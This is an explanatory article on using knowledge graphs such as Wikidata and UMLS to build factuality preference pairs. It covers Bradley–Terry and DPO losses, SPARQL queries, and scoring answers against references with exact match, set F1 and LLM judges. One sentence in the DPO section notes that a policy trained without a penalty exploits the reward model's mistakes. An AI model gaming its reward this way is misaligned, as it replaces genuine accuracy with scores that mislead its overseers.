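# Using Knowledge Graphs to Build Factuality Preference Pairs for Reward Models

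## What are reward models, preference pairs and knowledge graphs?

A factuality preference pair is two answers to the same question, with a label that marks the more accurate answer as better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use such pairs in training to make their models state fewer falsehoods. Labeling the pairs by hand is slow and expensive because someone has to check the facts. A knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, can make labeling cheaper. A program can draw a question and its correct answer from the graph, then compare a language model's answers with the correct one.

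### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. This teaches it grammar and many facts, but answering questions is a different skill from predicting web pages, so developers train the model further. Much of this later training follows a method OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The method turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. First, contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the resulting model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the first model so that its answers earned higher scores from the second.

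This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The **policy** is the model that writes the answers, and the **reward model** is the model that scores them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a number. It scores answers in place of human raters, who couldn't keep up with the number of answers the policy writes during training.

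A reward model learns from **preference pairs**. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which makes it the *chosen* answer of the pair and "Jacob Zuma" the *rejected* one. The label records only this preference, so the pair doesn't show whether the rater knew who the president was or simply liked the fuller answer.

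A single ranking yields many preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning it fitted its training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt together in one training step.

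### The Bradley–Terry loss

To learn from pairs, a reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about which answer wins. The standard rule dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score of answer $y$ to question $x$. The predicted probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is

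$$\sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The **Bradley–Terry loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big).$$

Training changes the reward model's internal numbers so as to make this loss small on average over all the pairs.

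Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted probability is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The size of the loss gradient with respect to each score is one minus the predicted probability, so it is about four and a half times as large when the pair is in the wrong order.

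The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change the result. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores for answers to different questions may not be comparable. The loss also has no term for how much better the chosen answer is, so a pair whose rejected answer gets one date wrong counts the same as one whose rejected answer is entirely invented, unless the dataset's builders account for the difference.

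### DPO: the same pairs without a separate reward model

Developers then train the policy to earn high scores from the reward model, subtracting a penalty if it drifts too far from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. This stage takes a lot of computation because the policy must keep generating new answers throughout training and the reward model must score them.

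Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now widely known as **DPO**. They began from the fact that the last stage of RLHF has an exact solution on paper. The best possible policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy: it is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the question. That last term is practically impossible to compute. But the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two answers to the same question, so the term cancels. What remains is the **DPO loss**:

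$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. (The "ref" stands for "reference" but is unrelated to the reference answers from a knowledge graph.) The two log-ratios replace the reward model's scores, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

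At the start of training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the policy twice as likely as the frozen copy to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one. The difference inside the sigmoid is then about 0.14, and the loss is about 0.63. The loss again depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it by making the rejected answer much less likely, even if the chosen one becomes no more likely. This is a drawback if the goal is to teach the policy to state the correct fact.

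### Why ordinary preference labels are a weak guide to facts

Both losses take the labels as given. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are judgments, not ground truth, and that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Labelers also disagree with one another; the contractors in the InstructGPT project agreed about 73% of the time.

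*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much different types of error lower human ratings of model outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in the outputs, and a separate group rated the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, and raters might weigh factual errors more heavily in the answer to a direct factual question.

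The same paper has stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which the researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. So even raters whose only task is to look for errors respond partly to tone. Hosking and colleagues suggest that people rely on surface qualities such as fluency because checking facts takes effort.

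Verifying claims takes considerable effort. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators verified 1,913 claims from language models' answers, finding the evidence for each one themselves, at about $7.50 per claim. At that price, labeling a pair of answers with ten claims each would cost $150.

Many developers now save money by using an **LLM judge**, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. A judge that works from memory also has trouble spotting factual errors. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated 100 pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one answer of each pair. Human annotators declared a tie in 18% of cases and picked the more accurate answer in about 77% of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked it 63%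 of the time when simply asked to select the better text, compared with 50% for guessing. A fuller prompt, which also had GPT-4o write its own answer for comparison, raised this to 78%. When GPT-4o could use a tool that checked claims on the web, it reached 81% with the simple prompt and 80% with the fuller one.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer judges probably catch more of the planted errors. In the same study, judges without tools did very well on short answers, between a word and a sentence long. Those questions came from TruthfulQA, a public test built around popular misconceptions, so the result may not hold for obscure facts. The case for an outside reference looks strongest where answers are long or the facts are little known.

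*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that as answers grow longer, models run out of facts they reliably know and add more speculative details, which leads to more errors. Rewarding long answers therefore works against accuracy. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) observe in *FLAME* that standard rewards often favour longer and more detailed answers.

### Knowledge graphs

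Researchers still disagree about what counts as a **knowledge graph**. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines the term broadly as a graph of data about the real world, in which nodes represent entities and edges represent relations between them. An entity can be a person, a city, a disease or anything else someone wants to record facts about.

An edge and the two nodes it joins form a **triple** of subject, relation and object. A common example is (Paris, capital of, France), which also appears in Liu, Lv and colleagues' *PretrainRL* (2026), a method that applies the DPO loss to triples. The order matters because (France, capital of, Paris) is false.

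Triples that share an entity form a **path**, and each triple on the path is one **hop**. For example, (Louvre, located in, Paris) and (Paris, capital of, France) form a path of two hops. Together they answer the question "The Louvre is in the capital of which country?", which neither triple could answer alone. The answer found in the graph, here France, is the **reference answer**. A reference answer can also be a set, such as the list of all countries that border France. Special query languages can follow such paths automatically, so a program can produce questions with their reference answers in bulk.

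Wikidata is the best-known open knowledge graph. Volunteers edit it, the Wikimedia Foundation hosts it alongside Wikipedia, and by early 2025 it held about 1.65 billion statements on almost every subject. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), is a more specialised resource for medicine. The NLM's *UMLS Metathesaurus* fact sheet describes its core as a thesaurus of biomedical concepts, their synonyms and the relationships between them. The May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names, or roughly five names per concept, from 195 source vocabularies, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). The synonyms are useful for checking answers, because a model that writes "heart attack" should not lose marks when the reference answer is "myocardial infarction". Medical graphs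 are also already used to create training material. In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) followed paths through one to generate 24,000 tasks and trained a language model directly on them.

No knowledge graph is complete. When the people who maintain a graph lack a piece of information, they leave out the edge for it. Hogan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary tourism database that lists a food truck festival without its start and end dates, though the festival has both. Users of such a graph therefore generally adopt the **open-world assumption**, which treats a fact missing from the graph as unknown rather than false.

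### From graph to pairs in four steps

1. A program selects a triple or a path from the graph and turns it into a question with a reference answer. The path through Paris gives "The Louvre stands in the capital of which country?", with the reference answer "France".
2. The policy writes several answers to the question. Some may be right and some wrong, and one may be an **abstention**, an answer such as "I don't know" that declines to state a fact.
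3. A program or an LLM judge compares each answer with the reference and gives it a **factuality score**, a number that says how well the two agree. "France" might earn 1 and "Italy" 0, while the score for "I don't know" is up to the designer.
4. The scores put the answers in order, and any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring answer as the chosen one. Developers can then use the pairs to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or to train the policy itself with DPO.

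## How does a knowledge graph supply a question and its reference answer?

The simplest way to get a question from a knowledge graph is to hide the object of one triple. Hiding France in (Paris, capital of, France) gives the question "What is Paris the capital of?", with France as the reference answer. For a question with several right answers, a program can run a query that collects every entity that fits. For a harder question, it can follow a path of several hops and have a language model write both the question and the answer, though that answer doesn't always match the graph.

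### One triple and a template

Two well-known question sets were built from Wikidata using the first method. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced EntityQuestions to test systems that search for passages containing an answer. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues introduced PopQA to measure what kinds of facts language models remember. Both are test sets, and neither team trained a reward model, but the same method can produce training questions.

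For PopQA, the researchers chose 16 relations and wrote a template for each by hand, such as "Who was the director of [subj]?" A program drew random triples with these relations from Wikidata and replaced [subj] with the subject's name, producing about 14,000 questions. The researchers also tried other wordings, but their results changed little.

EntityQuestions has 24 relations and uses stricter criteria for choosing facts. Its triples come from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences, so that every answer would appear somewhere in Wikipedia. It includes only relations with more than 2,000 triples in T-REx and excludes any that were hard to turn into a clear question. It also excludes relations with few possible answers, such as gender, because these would have distorted the test of the search systems.

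Relations with few possible answers are also a problem for preference pairs, because a model can often guess the answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models asked for the color of something tended to give the most common answer, red. A name in the question can also reveal the answer. For example, EntityQuestions includes a question about the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, and the answer is Marseille. A lucky guess looks the same as knowledge, so pairs from such questions would partly train a reward model to prefer good guesses.

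### A query that returns a set

Hiding one object goes wrong when the subject has several. Wikidata's facts about Switzerland's neighbors take the form of five triples:

- (Switzerland, shares border with, Austria)
- (Switzerland, shares border with, France)
- (Switzerland, shares border with, Germany)
- (Switzerland, shares border with, Italy)
- (Switzerland, shares border with, Liechtenstein)

A program that takes its reference answer from a single triple might ask "Which countries border Switzerland?" and mark "France" as wrong because the triple names another country. PopQA avoids this by using a triple $(S, R, O)$ to write the question, then accepting every entity $E$ for which $(S, R, E)$ is in the graph.

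Finding all such entities takes a query, which is a triple with a blank in it. In SPARQL, the query language that Wikidata uses, the query for Switzerland is:

```
SELECT ?country ?countryLabel
WHERE {
  wd:Q39 wdt:P47 ?country .
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en". }
}
```

The blank, `?country`, takes the place of the triple's object. Wikidata gives every entity and relation a number, so Switzerland is Q39 and "shares border with" is P47. The prefix `wd:` marks an entity, and `wdt:` marks a relation that leads directly to its value. The `SERVICE` line fetches names in a chosen language, as the Wikidata Query Service tutorial's *Basic SPARQL query* explains. Without it, the query would return only numbers. The reference answer is the set {Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Liechtenstein}. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Geography* page lists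 the same five neighbors.

It helps to read a relation's definition before using it. CityGraph defines *shares border with (P47)* to include borders by land or water, even if they share only a single point. This makes no difference for Switzerland, which has a land border with all five neighbors. But Japan has no land borders and could still have neighbors under this definition, so the question "Which countries border Japan?" would need to mention the sea.

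In PopQA, any one answer from the reference set is correct. "Which countries border Switzerland?" asks for the whole set, so "France" is true but incomplete. The graph looks the same in both cases, so whoever builds the dataset has to record whether an answer needs one member of the set or all of them.

### A path and a language model

Templates become clumsy when a question depends on several facts, so Dedhia and colleagues had language models write their 24,000 medical tasks. They started from a graph with 9,958 nodes and 44,561 edges, which other researchers had built from the disease part of UMLS and a database of drugs. They ignored three relations that only sort concepts into categories, such as "is a subtype of", so that the questions wouldn't test knowledge of UMLS's categories.

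A program picks a starting node and a path length of one, two or three hops, with each length equally likely. At every node, it lists the edges that lead to nodes not yet on the path and follows one at random. The researchers stopped at three hops because longer paths often ran through weak or meaningless connections. They kept the few good long paths for testing.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is then given the whole path and told to write an exam question for advanced medical students. The question must describe a patient and require reasoning along the path, but not state the connection. It must also offer four options, with exactly one clearly correct. An automatic check removes questions with broken formatting or nearly identical options. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then writes a *reasoning trace*, a step-by-step explanation of how to reach the answer. It is given the path but told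 not to mention it.

The last step is a correctness filter. Two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5-72B, receive the question, trace, answer and path, and check whether everything is medically accurate and follows from the path. A task is kept only if it passes both checks. The second model is useful because Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions it is checking.

Some of the examples printed in the paper show problems that can go uncaught. One test question is based on a path that leads from a rare lung disease to high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and then to nitric oxide, a treatment. Nitric oxide should be the answer, but it isn't among the four options. The option marked correct is sildenafil, another drug for the same condition. Sildenafil may be a medically sound answer, but it came from Gemini and not from the path.

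A different fault appears in a training example whose path ends at a sign of Turner syndrome, an unusual angle of the elbow. The option marked correct describes that sign, but another option, "Webbed neck and short stature", also fits the syndrome. This is acknowledged in the reasoning trace, where the elbow is chosen because it is the more common sign, but the path does not include that fact. Both graders passed the task.

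These printed examples show that a question can start from a correct path and still have a reference answer that the graph doesn't support, but they are too few to show how common such faults are. A program could catch the sildenafil case by using UMLS's lists of synonyms to check that the correct option names one end of the path. The Turner case is harder to catch because the program would also have to check the wrong options against the graph.

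Dedhia and colleagues also had to keep their training questions apart from ICD-Bench, their test of 3,675 questions in 15 categories of disease, which uses paths of two to five hops. They removed every training question whose path exactly matched a test path, and used a filter based on runs of 18 words to remove questions whose text was too similar. They allowed paths to overlap in part because they wanted to see whether a model could combine facts it had learned separately. A high score on ICD-Bench is therefore evidence that a model can combine facts, but weaker evidence of how it handles facts it never saw in training. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) reuses the test questions and the method, but describes a stricter separation, by entity as well as by path. Testing whether a reward model can judge unfamiliar facts would require something like that stricter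 rule.

### What a usable reference needs

A correct triple can still make a bad reference answer, most often because people have several names for the same thing. Wikidata stores **aliases**, or alternative names, for many entities. Each PopQA question comes with the aliases of its subject and object and a list of possible answers (*Dataset Card for PopQA*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022). For the Swiss question, the aliases should let "Principality of Liechtenstein" count as Liechtenstein.

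Extra aliases can lead a program to accept wrong answers. A PopQA question in *ballast evalsets*, a collection of test questions, asks for George Rankin's occupation and accepts "politician", "political leader", "political figure", "polit." and "pol". A program that only checks whether an answer contains one of these strings would also accept "police officer", because it contains "pol".

The set of answers must also be complete. PopQA asks who produced the film *The Faculty* and accepts Robert Rodriguez. In one experiment, GPT-3 answered Elizabeth Avellan, who also produced the film. Her name was marked wrong because it was missing from the list of accepted answers, even though the query had worked as intended.

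Facts that change need a date. Wikidata often keeps old values beside new ones, and editors can rank a value as preferred, normal or deprecated. According to course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a query with `wdt:` returns only the preferred values if there are any, and otherwise returns all the normal ones. It never returns deprecated values.

A simple query for a current fact works well only if an editor has marked the current value as preferred. Wikidata's help page on ranks gives the example of Hillary Clinton, whose entry lists former positions such as senator and secretary of state, all of which should have the normal rank. With no preferred value among them, a query for her position would return every job she used to have. It is safer to check the dates attached to each statement. For example, a sample query in a University of Chile collection (2018) finds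 cities with a female mayor and excludes former mayors by skipping every statement that has an end date. The builder should also save the date of the query, and preferably put it in the question, because the correct answer may change before someone trains on it.

Sometimes the missing detail is a place. *Star Wars* has several release dates in Wikidata because it opened at different times in different countries, according to the *Property paths* page of the Wikidata Query Service tutorial. The question "When did *Star Wars* come out?" needs to include a country to have a single answer.

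Finally, the question should have only one reading. Templates often fail here because they refer to entities by name, and entities with different numbers in the graph can share a name. PopQA includes the question "In what country is Pierre?", which refers to the city in South Dakota. Another of its questions is about the occupation of Michael Shelley, and the reference answer is "singer-songwriter". When the researchers gave GPT-3 a Wikipedia passage about a different Michael Shelley, it answered that he was an applied mathematician. This is true of that Shelley, but in a preference pair it would become the rejected answer.

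Liu and colleagues open their paper on PretrainRL with a similar case. They ask for the capital of Arno and treat a model's answer of "Rome" as an error, since the correct answer is Florence. Most people know the Arno as a river, but the question makes sense only for the department of Napoleon's empire of the same name.

The question template can be vague. EntityQuestions uses "Where was [E] born?", and a country would be a truthful answer, while PopQA uses the more specific "In what city was [subj] born?" EntityQuestions also uses "Where is [E] located?" for two relations, the place where something stands and the administrative district around it.

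A builder can search the graph for other entities with the same name and drop the question if any of them would give a different answer, or add a fact to the question that rules them out. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists and then added one fact that only one of them matched. The added fact makes the reference clear, but it also changes what the question tests. In one version of the test, between 2.5% and 37% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model and its settings. The models that gave these wrong answers often answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

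### Famous and obscure entities

The choice of entities determines how hard the questions are. If the policy always answers correctly, there is no worse answer to reject and so no preference pair. A capable model would rarely miss a neighbor of Switzerland, so the Swiss question would yield few pairs.

Language models do worse on questions about obscure entities. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the best version of GPT-3 answered about 35% of all PopQA questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views. Larger models did better mainly on the popular subjects. Those models date from 2022, but Liu and colleagues found that a small recent model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answered only 13% of PopQA correctly. When they collected several likely answers to each question, at least one was right for 32% of the questions. For the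 other 68%, there was no correct answer to use as the preferred one in a pair unless the builder supplied the reference answer.

Questions that people write tend to be about famous subjects. A random draw from Wikidata has the opposite bias, because most of its entities are obscure. The makers of PopQA wanted both kinds and had to favor the better-known ones. They counted how often a subject's names appeared in a large sample of web text, and called this number $f$. For each triple the program drew a random number $R$ between 0 and 1 and kept the triple only if

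$$f > e^{8R - 6}.$$

If $f$ is a plain count, a subject that never appears in the sample is always excluded, one that appears once has a 75% chance of being kept, and one that appears eight or more times is always kept. The rule therefore removes many of the most obscure subjects but keeps every subject above a low threshold. The program also stopped taking triples for a relation once it had 2,000. EntityQuestions does not filter subjects by how often they appear. It draws up to 1,000 facts at random for each relation, and most of its subjects are little known.

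Dedhia and colleagues spread questions across the graph without measuring fame. Their program counts how many times each node has appeared on a path. If node $i$ has appeared $f_i$ times, its chance of being chosen as the next starting point is proportional to $1/(f_i + 1)$, so a node that has appeared nine times is a tenth as likely to be chosen as one that has never appeared. But this rule only affects where a path starts. After that, the program follows edges at random, and these lead more often to nodes with many connections, so common conditions can still appear in a large share of the questions.

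## How is a model's answer scored against the reference?

How good an answer looks depends on how a program compares it with the reference. Take the question "Which countries border Switzerland?" again, and suppose the policy writes five answers:

- A: "Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein."
- B: "Austria, France, Germany and Italy."
- C: "Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia."
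- D: "Spain and France."
- E: "I don't know."

Answer A is complete. B is true but leaves out Liechtenstein. C names Slovenia and D names Spain, neither of which borders Switzerland. E is an abstention. The strictest scoring method accepts only A, while the loosest can give even D a high score.

### Exact match with aliases

**Exact match** scores an answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The program usually ignores capitalization and punctuation, then uses the graph's aliases to replace each name with the entity it stands for. When the reference is a set, the answer must contain exactly the same entities, in any order. Answer A scores 1, and the other four score 0.

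Exact match takes little compute and almost never accepts a wrong answer if the aliases are sound. But it rejects many correct answers because models word them differently from the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, marked 1,288 answers from eight language models by hand and compared their verdicts with exact match. The correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One common mismatch was an answer of "93.5%" when the reference was "93.5".

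That figure probably makes exact match look worse than it is. In the hand-marked sample, none of Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched the reference exactly, but on two of the full datasets 34% and 61% did. The sample therefore seems to contain unusually many mismatches. Ho and colleagues sensibly suggest accepting every exact match and sending only the remaining answers to an LLM judge.

Exact match also gives every imperfect answer the same score. Five answers can form ten pairs, but B, C, D and E all score 0, so only the four pairs that include A have a better-scoring answer.

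### Precision, recall and F1

Partial credit solves this problem. **Precision** is the share of the named entities that are in the reference, and **recall** is the share of the reference that the answer names. **F1** combines them. If $P$ is the set of entities in the answer and $G$ the set in the reference, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}.$$

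Answer B names four countries, all correct, so its F1 is $2 \times 4 / (4 + 5)$, or about 0.89. Answer D names two, one of them correct, so its F1 is $2 \times 1 / (2 + 5)$, or about 0.29.

| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all five | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: all but Liechtenstein | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| C: Slovenia instead of Liechtenstein | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
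| D: Spain and France | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| E: "I don't know" | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All five answers now have different scores, so all ten pairs are available. *KBQA-R1* (2026) already uses this measure to train a language model. The model learns to answer questions by querying Freebase, an older knowledge graph, and its reward is mainly the F1 between its answers and the correct ones. It can answer with Freebase's identifiers, which avoids the problem of alternative names.

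Papers on question answering often use "F1" differently, to mean the overlap between the *words* of an answer and those of the reference. In the study by Ho and colleagues, word F1 had a correlation of 0.40, little better than exact match.

Set F1 is also seriously flawed, because it ranks D above E even though D states a falsehood and E doesn't. A reward model trained on that pair would learn that a bad guess with one correct name is better than admitting ignorance. Giving precision more weight, as the common $F_{0.5}$ variant does, doesn't help. It raises D from 0.29 to 0.38, because D's precision is higher than its recall, and leaves E at 0. Any answer with at least one correct name beats an abstention under every version of the formula, so the builder has to decide separately where abstention should rank.

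F1 rewards guessing in longer answers too. Suppose a model is sure of the four countries in B and is considering a fifth. A correct guess raises its F1 from 0.89 to 1.00, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.80. Guessing therefore raises its expected F1 whenever the chance of being right is above about 44%. A user who would rather have a missing country than an invented one needs a measure that rewards guessing only when that chance is higher.

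### An LLM judge that sees the reference

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer in almost any wording. Its prompt includes the reference, so it only has to check whether the model's answer agrees with that text, not recall which countries border Switzerland. This is easier than GPT-4o's task in the planted-error experiment described earlier, which was to compare long answers without a reference.

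Many judge prompts are based on the one for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The judge labels each answer CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED. According to the copy in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), correct answers "fully contain the important information in the gold target" (the reference answer) and don't contradict it. The prompt illustrates this with the names of Barack Obama's children. In the *SealQA* (2025) version, "Malia." is incorrect because it leaves out Sasha, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan." is incorrect because it adds a false name, and "I don't know." is not attempted.

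*Cortex* (2026) condenses these rules into a few lines. Its key instruction is to choose INCORRECT if the answer "is wrong, incomplete, contradictory, or adds a false claim." Under this rule, A is correct, E is not attempted, and B, C and D are incorrect. The judge separates the falsehood in D from the abstention in E, but puts B, which contains no falsehood, in the same class as D.

Other prompts are much more lenient. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, tell their judge to accept a partial answer or one with extra information, as long as the key facts are accurate, so B would pass. They also tell it to accept an answer that matches any one of several references. This works for their questions, which have a single answer with several possible names. But if a builder entered the five neighbors of Switzerland as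 five references, the judge could pass D for naming France.

In one of their experiments, GPT-4o answered questions from Complex WebQuestions, a set built on Freebase. Exact match marked 55.2% of its answers correct, while the judge marked 75.3% correct. The 20-point gap must include correct answers that exact match missed, but because the judge's prompt is so lenient, it may also include answers that a stricter judge would fail.

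#### How often judges agree with people

On short answers, good judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as judges and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human annotators averaged 0.801 with one another, and 27 of the 54 judges reached the human level. Ho and colleagues found that their best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, had a correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts. It did especially well on numbers and worse on job titles, so it may be less reliable on questions about someone's occupation. They found no sign that judges favored answers from their own model, so the policy and the judge could perhaps be the same model.

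Partial answers are harder to grade. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect, and language models graded the same answers. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the person 84% of the time if "incomplete" counted as a match and 69% if it didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but the disagreement is partly due to the task, since people can also disagree about how much an answer may leave out.

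The direction of the errors also matters. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. In another 10.8% of cases, the judge failed an answer that the raters had passed, and in only 0.9% it passed one that they had failed. The judge failed about 15% of the answers that the raters considered correct, sometimes because they were true but not specific enough. A true but brief answer like this could become the rejected one in a preference pair.

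A judge's agreement with people on whole systems can also overstate how well it scores the single answers in a preference pair. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, reports that the judge Llama 3.3 70B ranked whole systems almost exactly as people did, with correlations mostly above 0.95. For single answers, the correlations for LLM judges were around 0.6 to 0.8. Errors largely cancel out in a system's average, but a preference pair depends on just two scores. The judge's mistakes also tended to fall on the same questions whichever model answered them, so generating more answers to those questions would not fix the problem.

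#### Judging one item at a time

A judge that sees a whole list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) reports that such verdicts agree poorly with human ones. Such a judge could accept Answer C, which has four correct neighbors and one false one.

The scoring method combines the judge with set F1. A program splits the answer into items and counts the words each item shares with each reference item. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap, and the judge decides whether the items in each pair mean the same thing. Unpaired items count as wrong. Because each reference item can be paired only once, an answer that names France twice gets credit for it once. The program then calculates precision, recall and F1 from the judge's decisions.

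Word overlap determines which items are compared, and the judge decides whether they match. "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" share only one word, but the judge can recognise them as the same team. It can also reject a match between two items that differ only in the year, 2000 in one and 2002 in the other, even though they share almost all their words. However, an item needs some word overlap to reach the judge. In a worked example from the paper, a wrong film title shares no words with the one remaining reference title, so it isn't paired with anything and automatically counts as wrong. "Deutschland" would presumably fail against "Germany" for the same reason, unless the program first looked it up among the graph's aliases.

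Human graders labeled 3,313 list items from three models to test the method. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with them on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.793. Word overlap alone matched the human labels on 89.3%. The F1 scores for whole answers correlated at 0.965 with those calculated from the human labels. A much smaller judge, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, gave scores that differed from the larger judge's by only 0.02 on average, so grading a large training set this way need not be expensive.

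Even so, 92.8% is low enough to allow errors in close pairs. If mistakes were independent, all five items in an answer would get the right grade only about 69% of the time. Marking one correct country in B as wrong would lower its F1 from 0.89 to 0.67, below C's 0.80.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran give no credit for facts outside the required list, because they also want to test whether models follow formatting instructions. For example, one model listed undefeated basketball teams and added a sentence below the list about how their tournaments ended, and that sentence received no credit. This rule is unsuitable for factuality pairs because a reward model trained on such scores would learn to prefer a certain layout as well as factual accuracy.

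### Extracting triples from longer answers

When an answer is a paragraph, there is no list to split. A program can instead turn the text into triples and look them up in the graph. Consider the sentence "Switzerland uses the franc, and it borders Italy and Slovenia." An **extractor**, usually a language model trained or prompted for the task, should return three triples:

- (Switzerland, currency, Swiss franc)
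- (Switzerland, shares border with, Italy)
- (Switzerland, shares border with, Slovenia)

To do this, the program has to work out that "it" means Switzerland, translate "borders" into the graph's name for the relation, and link each name to the right entity. It then searches Wikidata for each triple, and would find the first two but not the third. Under the open-world assumption, the program can count Slovenia as an error only if it has reason to believe the graph's list of neighbors is complete.

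#### Alignment with knowledge graph feedback

Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind at Ant Group to improve small models' answers to medical questions, for which they had little labeled data. In *Efficient Knowledge Infusion via KG-LLM Alignment*, they call the scoring step "alignment with knowledge graph feedback".

They built their own graphs by labeling about 100 examples per dataset, training a language model to extract triples, and running it over a large collection of medical text. They discarded any triple that was missing a part, used a relation that wasn't on their list, or had a subject or object that didn't appear in the source text. In a check of 200 samples, 85% of the triples in the Chinese graph and 89% in the English one were correct. They later used the same extractor on the models' answers, so errors could enter on both sides of the comparison.

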